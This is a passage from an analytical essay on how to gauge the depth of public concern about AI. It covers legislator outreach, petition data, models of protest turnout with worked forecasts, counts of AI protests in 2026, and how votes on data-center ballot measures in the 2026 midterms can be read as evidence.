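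### Form messages and personal ones

Writing to a legislator can take much more effort than signing a petition or pledge, or almost none if a campaign supplies the text, and legislators' staff know this. For *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked staff what would influence an undecided lawmaker. Among them, 94% said in-person visits from constituents would have at least some influence, compared with 92% for individually written emails and 56% for identical form emails.

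Staff may overestimate how much careful letters sway them compared with large numbers, so experiments on actual votes are useful. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive a campaign's emails about a smoke-free workplace bill, and found that the emails increased support for it. Bergan and Richard Cole later found that constituents' phone calls made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. State legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do, so the effect on Congress could be much smaller.

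Offices also have reason to doubt that the senders are real. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that a campaign funded by broadband companies had sent Congress more than half a million letters in the names of people who had not agreed to them.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported in its 2025 impact report that just over 30,000 people had used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers. That is about five messages each, perhaps because one person can write to several lawmakers at once. The message total had passed 195,000 by June 2026. The count of people is the better figure for estimating how many people are concerned.

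Figures in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, allow a rough estimate of how many of the group's subscribers take part in its campaigns. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. If each sender wrote once, about 20% of British subscribers took part. If each wrote five times, about 4% did. Either rate would be respectable for a mailing list, but these people had already chosen to hear from the group, so neither rate can be applied to the general public.

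According to the analysis, those emails won over roughly 5 to 10 members of Parliament across both houses. ControlAI's staff have had more success in person, and say that about half of the UK lawmakers they brief go on to support the campaign. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that one staff member in Canada had briefed more than 135 lawmakers by late November 2026, and that more than 40 parliamentarians there now publicly support ControlAI's statement. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of briefings. A long list of supportive politicians is also poor evidence of public concern, since persuasive staff can win that support without many constituents writing in.

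### Data to request from a petition's owner

The owner of a petition usually has most of the missing information. Links to Ekō's other AI petition, *Say No To Reckless AI*, can carry tags that identify the type of website, campaign and message that brought a visitor there, so Ekō could probably work out how many signatures came from each. Owners can share these totals without revealing anyone's name.

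| Data to request | What the data would help establish |
|---|---|
| Number of confirmed email addresses, duplicates removed, and overlap with partner petitions | How many people signed |
| Names collected by invitation before launch, and the number of invitations declined | How much of the list is a selected elite |
| Signatures per day | Whether support is still growing or came from one burst of news |
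| Visits and signatures from each advertisement, mailing list, video and personal link | What share of the people reached agreed to sign |
| Country and postcode totals | How many signers a legislator represents, or live near an event |
| The exact text, any changes to it, and signers' comments | Which harm people had in mind |
| For message campaigns, the number of senders, messages per sender and share of messages edited | How much effort people made |
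| For conditional pledges, the date of each pledge and how many people have recently reconfirmed | How many promises are still current |
| The number of signers who later received a request to write, donate or attend, and the number who did | The conversion rate from signing to costlier action |

The last row matters most for judging depth. A petition with 5,000 signers, 400 of whom later came to a meeting when asked, is better evidence that people will act on their concern than one with 300,000 signers whom nobody has contacted since.

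## Estimating protest turnout from sympathy and RSVPs

March organizers usually have only a poll of public sympathy and a list of registrations to help them decide how many stewards to recruit and how large a square to book. The poll will overestimate turnout many times over. Registrations are more accurate, but they can be too high or, as a London march in February 2026 suggests, too low.

### Four steps from sympathy to the street

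In 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against a plan to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch thesis *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*. That was just under 4% of the population, though a large majority opposed the missiles. Klandermans and Oegema (1987), in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, studied a community south of Amsterdam to find out at what stage the other opponents had dropped out.

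They divided taking part in the demonstration into four steps. A person has to sympathize with the movement's aims and methods, hear from someone who is recruiting marchers, want to go, and overcome any remaining obstacles. Everyone who completes the first step is part of the movement's mobilization potential, the people it could recruit.

| Step | Share of all residents | Share of those who passed the previous step |
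|---|---|---|
| Sympathized | 74% | 74% |
| Also heard from the movement | 59% | 80% |
| Also wanted to go | 10% | 17% |
| Marched | 4% | 40% |

Of the 70 percentage points lost between sympathy and attendance, 49 were lost at the third step, among people who opposed the missiles and had heard about the march but did not want to go. Obstacles accounted for only 6 points, although they stopped more than half of the people who wanted to go.

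*Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes what separated the marchers from other sympathizers. The marchers believed a demonstration would have some effect, and they knew other people who intended to go. Few expected it to stop the missiles, but they thought it could push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race. Ordinary obstacles such as illness and work kept sympathizers away. The chapter's author, for example, missed a 2005 antiwar march in Indianapolis because a daughter developed a fever the night before.

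A similar pattern appeared in Pennsylvania after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Residents formed a group to keep the plant closed, and Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the people who agreed with its goals took part. Of the sympathizers who did not take part, 26% had not known that the group existed and 8% said nobody had invited them, so about a third had never decided whether to join in. Another 18% said they were busy with family and personal matters, and only 4% denied that the problem was serious.

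The steps matter for judging depth because the point at which people drop out affects what we can infer about their concern. We learn nothing about the concern of someone who never heard about a march, but if someone heard about it, lived nearby, had a free afternoon and did not want to go, that is fairly good evidence that their concern is not strong enough for marching or that they think marching is useless. Dana, the invented Ohio respondent who never answered her friend's invitation, reached the fourth step or came close.

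### Changing one's mind and failing to follow through

Dirk Oegema and Bert Klandermans returned to the missile campaign in *Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate* (1994). This time they studied a national petition, so their results concern signing rather than marching. They surveyed the public in four communities before and after the campaign, according to a research grant summary on Grantome, and millions of people eventually sent postcards opposing the missiles to the government.

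*Micromobilization* reports that 18.2% of the people who had said they would sign had changed their minds several months later, which Oegema and Klandermans called erosion. Of those who were still willing, 14.8% never signed, which they called nonconversion. So for every 100 people who intended to sign, about 18 changed their minds, 12 stayed willing but didn't sign, and 70 signed.

A 70% success rate is well above the 40% of motivated people who marched in The Hague, and above the median of 53% in Sheeran's health studies. Signing a postcard is much easier than spending a day in another city, so an organizer planning a march should expect a rate closer to 40%.

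Both groups of dropouts tended to be weakly committed to the campaign, but their social surroundings also differed from those of signers. People who changed their minds often lacked support from those around them, while people who stayed willing but did not sign often had no contact with anyone who had signed. This second group matters for AI campaigns because some of its members may have mobilizable concern and lack only a friend to prompt them to sign. The first group's concern looks shallow, since their support did not survive a delay of a few months.

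A campaign can also cause some of the erosion. The grant summary notes that support for an initially popular position may fall as it becomes politicized, because people start to follow their party's view. Limits on AI are popular with supporters of both main US parties, so a march that one party adopted could lose some sympathizers from the other before it happened.

### Multiplying the steps

The expected crowd is the number of people within reach multiplied by the rate at each step. In the Dutch case, 0.74 × 0.80 × 0.17 × 0.40 gives 0.04. No rate except perhaps the third is very low, but together they reduce the initial 74% of the population to 4%.

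Even a 4% turnout is exceptional, since mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population (Klandermans, *Collective Action*, 2015). Between 2002 and 2010, surveys in 16 European countries found that 6–7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration on any subject in the past year, while about a quarter had signed a petition.

The Dutch rates can't be applied directly to the 73% of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI and human survival. That figure measures concern about a risk, while the 74% of Dutch respondents who opposed the missiles objected to a particular government decision, which the demonstration asked the government to reverse. An American can fear extinction from AI but oppose a pause in its development, or support a pause but dislike marches. The mobilization potential for an AI march must therefore be smaller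 than 73%, but no published poll shows how much smaller.

The second step, reaching people, differs even more. The Dutch peace movement had reached 59% of the whole community, with help from churches, unions and parties. Even if PauseAI's British branch emailed 100,000 people about a march, the emails would reach less than 0.2% of the country's roughly 55 million adults. News stories and friends reach more people, but nobody has measured how many.

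Sympathy is very hard to infer from the size of a crowd, because turnout also depends on how many sympathizers the organizers reach. Suppose 10 million adults live close enough to London to attend a march about losing control of AI. If 60% of them (6 million) sympathize, the organizers reach 1% of the sympathizers, 5% of those reached want to go, and 40% of those who want to go manage it, then 1,200 people march. If only 6% (600,000) sympathize but the organizers reach 10% of them, and the other rates stay the same, 1,200 people still march.

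The multiplication also treats each rate as fixed, although changing one usually changes the others. Organizers tend to reach their keenest supporters first, so doubling the number of people they contact will not double the crowd. In the example, the organizers reached 60,000 sympathizers, of whom 5% wanted to go. If they contacted another 60,000 and only 1% of them wanted to go, the march would gain 240 people instead of 1,200.

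Whether people protest also depends on how many others they expect to attend, which is why the pledge to march on Washington takes effect only once 100,000 people have signed. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* found that in Germany, a larger expected crowd made left-leaning supporters more willing to protest but right-leaning supporters less willing.

### What a registration is worth

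Registering for a march at least shows that a person has heard about it and has some wish to go, so people who register have already passed the first two steps and part of the third. But people can also register for a free event to keep the option open, and they can cancel without penalty.

Medical appointments give a rough upper limit on how many people keep a free commitment. *Mobile phone messaging reminders for attendance at healthcare appointments* (Gurol-Urganci et al., 2013) combined randomized trials and found that 67.8% of patients attended without a reminder, 78.6% with a text message, and 80.3% with a phone call. The patients had a personal reason to go, and someone expected them at a particular time. A marcher is one of hundreds and nobody will notice an absence, so the rate for protests is probably lower. Many campaign organizers assume that about half of the people who sign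 up will come, which is consistent with the health studies but is a rule of thumb, not a research finding.

Online responses to a large political event can greatly overstate or understate turnout. In June 2020, Donald Trump's campaign reported more than a million requests for free tickets to a rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, but the city's fire department counted just under 6,200 people inside. TikTok users had encouraged one another to request tickets they would not use, and the pandemic probably kept some real supporters at home. The day before the Women's March in Washington in January 2017, 222,000 people had marked themselves on Facebook as going and 251,000 as interested. The crowd scientists Marcel Altenburg and Keith Still estimated that at least 470,000 people came, about twice the number who had said they were going.

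These two ratios, 0.6% and 212%, are not conversion rates, which count only registered people and cannot exceed 100%. The size of a crowd depends on three numbers:

attendance = registrations × conversion rate + unregistered arrivals

The ratio of attendance to registrations depends on both how many registrants show up and how many people come without registering. A march where nearly all registrants came and nobody else did can have the same ratio as one where most registrants stayed home and unregistered people took their place. The first would suggest that a small group has strong intentions, and the second that the organizers had reached many more people than they knew.

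A few volunteers can separate registered from unregistered marchers by asking, say, every fifth person whether they registered. If 40% say yes in a crowd of 300, about 120 marchers had registered and 180 had not. If the list had 240 names, the conversion rate was about 50%. Checking names at an entrance would be more exact, but marches rarely have one, and some people will not want to give their name.

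Event websites do not reliably show how many people attended. The page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* shows "7 Went". That could be the number who attended, but it may well be the number who registered, with the label changed to the past tense once the date passed.

### Crowds at AI protests in 2026

Nobody keeps an official count of AI protests. The figures below come from a PauseAI press release (2026); Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a journalist's account of the February march; Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026); KQED; Mills; and *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The estimate for March comes from someone who spoke at the event.

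| Date in 2026 | Event | Organizers' count | Other counts | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, February 28 | London, PauseAI, Pull The Plug and others | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull The Plug) | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) | Loss of control, jobs, children, data centers |
| A Saturday in March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Unknown | About 150 (a speaker) | Loss of control |
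| Saturday, July 11 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Unknown | "Low hundreds" (Sloan) | Loss of control, pace of development |
| Thursday, September 17 | San Francisco, outside the Dreamforce technology conference | Unknown | No confirmed count | Pace of development |
| Tuesday, October 20 | San Francisco, part of the freeze walkout | Unknown | About two dozen (KQED) | Company power, data centers |
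| Saturday, November 21 | London, PauseAI | Unknown | Around 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) | Loss of control |
| Saturday, December 5 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | Unknown | Hundreds (Mills) | Company power, data centers |

Two counts of the same march can differ without anyone exaggerating. In February, the estimate of 300 was for the busiest moment, while Pull The Plug's 500 covered everyone who came at any time, including to a discussion afterward. People arrive late and leave early, so a total for the day is normally larger than a peak. For November, "hundreds" and "around 1,000" could both describe a turnout of 900. The 1,000 figure may have come from PauseAI, which had an interest in a high number.

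Counting a crowd this small should not be difficult. Two people can stand at a narrow point on the route, each count the marchers as they pass, and compare results. For a crowd that stays in one place, the usual method is to estimate how many people occupy a small area and multiply by the number of such areas. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, popularized this method in the 1960s. Outsiders will find the count much easier to trust if the organizer also publishes how it was made.

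How useful a news report is for estimating turnout depends on when it was written. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that protesters were gathering, but the story appeared shortly after six in the morning. A count at that hour would have been little help in estimating the crowd at noon.

The October walkout is the only weekday event here with a count, and the smallest. Many people cannot leave work on a Tuesday, so the low turnout doesn't show that interest had collapsed since July. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that had launched only in August, organized the San Francisco rally as one of many across 50 cities and college campuses. If all 50 sites had attracted two dozen people each, the national total would have been 1,200, more than in London in November. But nobody has published the total, and San Francisco could easily have been above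 or below average.

The London numbers are easier to compare. A PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. Attendance rose to about 300 in February and to somewhere between several hundred and 1,000 in November. Concern may have grown in that time, but PauseAI could also contact more people after the wave of sign-ups in September, and either change could produce a larger crowd. The apparent fall between November 21 and December 5 is weak evidence that concern about loss of control declined, because the December march had different organizers and gave more attention to technology companies and the energy that data centers use. It also took place only two weeks later, and some people will not have wanted to spend a second cold Saturday marching.

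### Why the London registrations were too low

On February 5, PauseAI's registration page for the February march showed 92 people going. An organizer who applied the rule of half would have expected 46, but more than six times that many came.

There are two possible explanations, and the page doesn't show which is right. Some people presumably registered in the last three weeks, as often happens with free events. If the list eventually reached 500 and 60% of those people came, they would account for all 300 marchers, and the only mistake would have been checking the list too early. But if the list reached only 200, and the march drew half of those people plus 200 others who had never registered, even the final list would have suggested a crowd much smaller than the real one.

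Many marchers probably heard about the event somewhere other than PauseAI's page. PauseAI was one of several groups involved, and one attendee guessed that Pull The Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. The environmental group Global Action Plan also supported the march and was coordinating demonstrations against data centers the same weekend. Transformer found that data centers and water use came up often in conversations with marchers. Someone who came because of an email from an environmental group would have had little reason to visit PauseAI's page.

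A registration count is most useful when one organizer controls most of the publicity. For a coalition march, the groups should either use the same form or each report their own count, with duplicates removed. Otherwise an observer who finds one list may assume it covers the whole event and treat 92 registrations as evidence that almost nobody cared.

### Who brings people to a protest

Organizers and supporters of the March protest in San Francisco put up flyers and promoted it widely. But one of the speakers thought afterward that virtually everyone there knew someone else who was attending, and compared getting people to turn out to getting them to come and see a friend's band. This fits the research, but it is one person's impression, and a speaker is likely to know more of the crowd than a stranger would.

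In the 1983 Dutch study, friends, relatives and neighbors influenced who intended to march more than contact from a peace organization did. A personal invitation can move someone through several steps at once. They learn about the event, gain a reason to go that is unrelated to missiles or AI, may be offered a ride, and would disappoint someone by staying home.

*The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) examines who recruits others to protest, using data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations. The most active recruiters were strongly committed to the cause and had acquaintances inclined to take part. An equally committed activist whose friends dislike protests may recruit nobody.

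Studies of marchers alone cannot show why other people stayed away. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (Van Laer, 2017) used data on 2,100 actual and potential participants in a Belgian climate demonstration and found that personal networks and motivation played distinct roles at different stages of mobilization. This design is rare because researchers have to find potential marchers before the event and contact them again afterward, and nobody seems to have used it for AI protests.

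If the speaker's impression is right, the size of the San Francisco crowd, about 150 people, depended mainly on how far the organizers' social circle extended. We could then infer little from it about the many people in the city who worry about AI but know no activists. When the march passed a baseball stadium during a game in July, Sloan similarly guessed that the great majority of fans inside would agree more with the protesters than with the AI companies. Even if that guess about their sympathies is right, most of the fans had probably never considered joining.

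Organizers can borrow other groups' networks or build their own. Klandermans considers borrowing easier, because churches, unions and similar groups already know how to contact their members, but the partner may use the event for its own ends. In London in February, the coalition brought in illustrators, musicians and environmentalists, few of whom would have come to a march about extinction alone. But at least one attendee who feared extinction disliked most of the speeches and doubted they would come to another joint event with groups like these.

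A narrower demand can also attract people. Sloan joined the July march because its only demand was that each leading AI company's chief executive commit to pausing if the others credibly did the same. Sloan would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. A turnout forecast for one kind of march may therefore be inaccurate for the other, even in the same city with the same number of registrations.

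### A procedure for forecasting turnout

The best starting point is the organizer's own last event. These steps adjust its results for what will be different this time.

1. Project the final number of registrations. If 40% of registrations for the last march had arrived three weeks before it, divide the current count by 0.4.
2. Remove duplicates and obvious fakes, and merge the lists of partner groups.
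3. Multiply by the past conversion rate, using an event with the same kind of demand, on the same day of the week. An organizer with no history could start from 40–50%, based on the Dutch march and the health studies, and treat it as a guess.
4. Divide registrants by travel time if possible, because people who live two hours away will probably attend at a lower rate. A postcode on the form is enough.
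5. Adjust for reminders only if they differ from last time. In the medical trials, text messages raised attendance by about a sixth. The effect on a march could be smaller, since some people skip it because they no longer want to go, not because they forgot.
6. Add unregistered arrivals, using the share that volunteers found at the last event.
7. Adjust for weather in the final few days. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and a colleague found in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) that rain reduced attendance at the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009. The size of the effect on an AI march is unknown, so past wet and dry events in the same city are a better guide.
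8. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values, and publish the range.

Suppose a group has 200 registrations three weeks before a march and expects 500 by the day. Of those 500, it expects 350 to live within an hour of the march and 150 farther away. At the last march, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second attended, and 1.5 unregistered people came for every registrant who did. The group did not send reminders last time but will now, and it assumes they will raise registrants' attendance by a tenth. It also assumes the forecast rain will cut the whole crowd by a fifth.

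| Stage of the forecast | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Registrants within an hour | 350 × 0.5 | 175 |
| Registrants farther away | 150 × 0.2 | 30 |
| All registrants, after reminders | 205 × 1.1 | 226 |
| Unregistered arrivals | 205 × 1.5 | 308 |
| Total in dry weather | 226 + 308 | 534 |
| Total in rain | 534 × 0.8 | 427 |

The least certain number here is the 1.5 unregistered arrivals per registrant. The forecast in rain would fall to about 260 if the ratio were 0.5 and rise to about 670 if it were 3. Raising the assumed effect of reminders from a tenth to a sixth would add only about 11 people. An organizer with a few spare volunteers should therefore have them ask marchers how they heard about the event before working on the wording of reminder texts.

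The forecast can also help in judging depth if, within a few days, the group asks a sample of no-shows whether, on the morning of the march, they still wanted to go, and what stopped them. Some will be embarrassed and invent an excuse, so it helps to also invite them to another event at a more convenient time and place. Registrants who had changed their minds, or who turn down the easier event as well, probably had shallow concern. Those who were working that Saturday but come to a meeting near home on a Wednesday evening had mobilizable concern all along.

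## Reading votes as evidence

Far more people vote than march, and election officials count the votes, so turnout doesn't have to be estimated. But it is hard to tell what a vote was about. Someone choosing a senator in November 2026 had only one vote to respond to prices, corruption, the war with Iran, immigration, data centers and President Trump. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters, in which about 4 in 10 said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump and just under 2 in 10 wanted it to express support.

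A ballot measure puts one proposal to voters, with no party label beside the answers. A voter can choose a Republican senator because of taxes and then vote against a data center further down the same ballot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

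### Three readings of one election

Three results from November seem to conflict. In the CBS exit polls, over half of voters called data centers a major factor. In Cygnal's post-election poll, 1% said AI had driven their vote. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a pollster's review of the election, adds several surveys that help reconcile these results.

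| Source | Who took part | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS exit polls | Voters | Whether AI data centers were a factor | A major factor for over half |
| NBC exit poll | Voters | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | About 80,000 voters | Same subject, for "AI data centers" | About 1 in 4 crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29 | 1,952 registered voters | The most important of 15 issues in their vote | 3% data centers |
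| Cygnal | Voters, number unknown | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| Local measures, in Lundry's count | About 260,000 votes | Whether to restrict data centers | 73% for restriction |

The Cygnal figure is the hardest to check because Mills quotes it from Buchanan's webinar remarks without giving the question or the number of respondents. But other pollsters who made people choose a single issue got similar results. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number. NBC had no such interest, and its October poll also found that 3% considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports.

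The CBS and NBC exit polls may not be independent, because the networks have long shared fieldwork. AP's survey is separate, and its "about 1 in 4" is close to NBC's 23% for "crucial". The claim that data centers mattered to more than half of voters depends on including people who chose the weaker answer, "major".

Most voters in NBC's exit poll said several issues were crucial or major factors in their vote. 90% said this of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran, 73% of immigration enforcement, and 56% of AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. For most voters, data centers were not the most important issue.

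TrueDot also tested how much the wording affects the result by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. With roughly 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the questions.

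Dana, the invented respondent from Ohio, could provide evidence for both sides of this argument. She could honestly tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor in her Senate vote, tell Cygnal that her mother's care costs drove it, and vote for a local ban on the same day. Data centers also may not have changed her Senate vote, since a lifelong Democrat who calls them a major factor may mean only that they were one more reason to vote for the Democrat.

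### What the local measures isolate

Lundry counts 47 measures instead of 41, and restriction won in 46 of them. The count is higher because Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes zoning referendums and rules that opponents wrote to stop a data center, even where the ballot text doesn't mention one. Restriction won so often that the choice of list hardly matters.

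A habit of approving or rejecting whatever is on the ballot can't explain these results either. Voters said yes to 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and no to 13 that would have supported them. They had to read at least enough to know what a yes or no vote meant on each measure.

Wording affected the margins. The side favoring restriction averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine measures that didn't. It averaged 81% in ten advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers, and 51% in the five measures that only set up a procedure. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Some of them may have disliked data centers but seen no need for a new procedure that would also apply to a factory.

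Unlike answering a poll, voting on a measure has real consequences. A town that bans data centers may give up jobs, investment and property tax revenue, which Trapnell lists as possible benefits. Voters who knew about those benefits and still opposed data centers accepted that trade-off, so their opposition doesn't fit the definition of shallow concern. The 73% of local votes for restriction is also close to the 76% of respondents in the NBC and CBS exit polls who opposed a data center in their community, although those polls were national and the measures were local.

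But someone who has already come to vote for a governor needs only a few more seconds to vote on a data center, so 73% support for restriction doesn't mean that 73% would attend a planning meeting. Collecting signatures is much better evidence that people are concerned enough to act. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn each rezoning.

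A vote also counts the same whether the voter cares deeply or hardly at all. The share of voters who skip a question gives a partial indication of how many care. If 10,000 people vote for governor and 9,700 also vote on the data center, almost everyone with a ballot had some preference. If only 7,000 do, many did not care or did not understand the question. Voters usually skip measures lower on a ballot more often, so the best comparison is with a local question printed nearby. Election offices often publish these counts.

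The places that voted are not typical either. Measures reach the ballot where a developer has shown interest, residents have organized, or a council expects trouble. Of the 47 measures, 21 were in Ohio. The results are strong evidence about those communities but much weaker evidence about a city where nobody has proposed a data center.

### Whether opposing a building means fearing AI

In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were much more likely to oppose data centers close to home. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least 25 points of the local opposition therefore came from people who did not oppose data centers nationally. If people opposed data centers because they feared losing control of AI, location should matter little, since a dangerous system could be trained in Nevada as easily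 as in New Jersey.

Some people want AI but don't want data centers near them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC survey in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home.

Researchers disagree about which local harm matters most, partly because they have measured it differently. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% cited higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid, and 13% water use. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts let people explain their opposition in their own words. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% raised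 environmental damage and 15% their quality of life. One respondent feared that a data center would drain the region's water reserves.

*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, an analysis from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that the estimated link between electricity prices and opinions about data centers fell by about half once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But "quality of life" is broad enough to include noise, traffic, ugly buildings and even unease about AI. People who already dislike data centers may also predict that one would make life worse, so the prediction could be a result of their opposition as well as a cause.

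The votes could still reflect a wider anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. A vote against a council that approved a project in February can therefore be about who gets to make such decisions.

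Party differences are of limited help in separating these motives. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that restricted data centers, but individual voters did differ in the CBS exit poll, where 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. That 25-point gap is wider than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's figures on AI ending humanity, so the party pattern is no reason to dismiss fear of AI as a motive.

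A rough calculation suggests that fear of AI did not decide most of the measures. If TrueDot's 15% applied to everyone who voted for restriction, and that 15% had voted to allow data centers instead, average support for restriction would have fallen from 73% to 62%. If only the 23% who worried most about bills had switched, it would have fallen to 56%. If both groups had switched, restriction would have lost on average, with about 45%.

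An experiment could separate the motives more directly. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a building, including its acreage, noise, water use and electricity demand, but tell a random half that it will train AI and the other half that it will store hospital records. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second opposed it, about 10 points of the opposition would be due to AI. If both groups opposed it equally, people campaigning about loss of control of AI would have little reason to count these voters as supporters.

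### Candidates who campaigned on AI

Several candidates who ran against data centers won. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points, and Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas after promising to halt new data center approvals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees the issue's influence in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district.

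But Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, so many Democrats who hardly mentioned data centers also won. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because their opponents had adopted the same position. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts, which found that both parties became much more negative about data centers between 2024 and 2026. Even Abbott had grown more skeptical by Election Day. If both candidates agree on an issue, it can matter a lot to voters without affecting who wins. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

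Exit polls can't establish whether data centers influenced votes just by showing how their opponents voted. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. Most would have done so even if the issue had no influence, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up a third of voters, with the levels of opposition that CBS found. Suppose also that every Democrat votes for the Democratic candidate, every Republican votes for the Republican, and independents split evenly whatever they think of data centers. Democrats would win 56% of the votes of people who oppose a local data center, but only 33% of everyone else's. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that data centers had changed many votes, when in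 this example they changed none.

The same caution applies to a poll that Hart Research conducted for the campaign group Climate Power. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that the poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. An advantage on an issue is useful to a party, but this one doesn't mean that Democrats gained 21 points in the vote.

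These campaigns were about local buildings. Alex Bores's campaign for the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan was a closer test of AI safety as an issue. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict state regulation of AI, chose him as its first target.

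Even in this race, Bores's share of the vote can't be read as the share of Manhattan Democrats who care about losing control of AI. The race was a primary for an open seat with several well-known candidates, so voters were also comparing endorsements, experience and famous names. One of the attack ads was about work that Bores's former employer, the data company Palantir, did for the immigration authorities, rather than about AI. The attacks may also have brought Bores publicity that another assembly member would have struggled to get.

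Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing from Silicon Valley investors, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others, and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures show what the groups raised or received, and their spending on any one race can be much smaller. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the industry's groups backed candidates from both parties but struggled to turn their spending into victories.

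Political money often fails for reasons unrelated to the issue behind it, so that result isn't necessarily a public verdict on AI. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments and estimates that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. It found effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on party labels. A large advertising campaign is therefore more likely to have mattered in a primary like Bores's than in a general election.

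### Predicted votes and claimed votes

Before an election, pollsters often ask people whether they will vote and then report the opinions of "likely voters". In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (2014), Todd Rogers and Masahiko Aida compared people's answers with official records of who had voted. They used seven surveys from three US elections, with 29,403 respondents.

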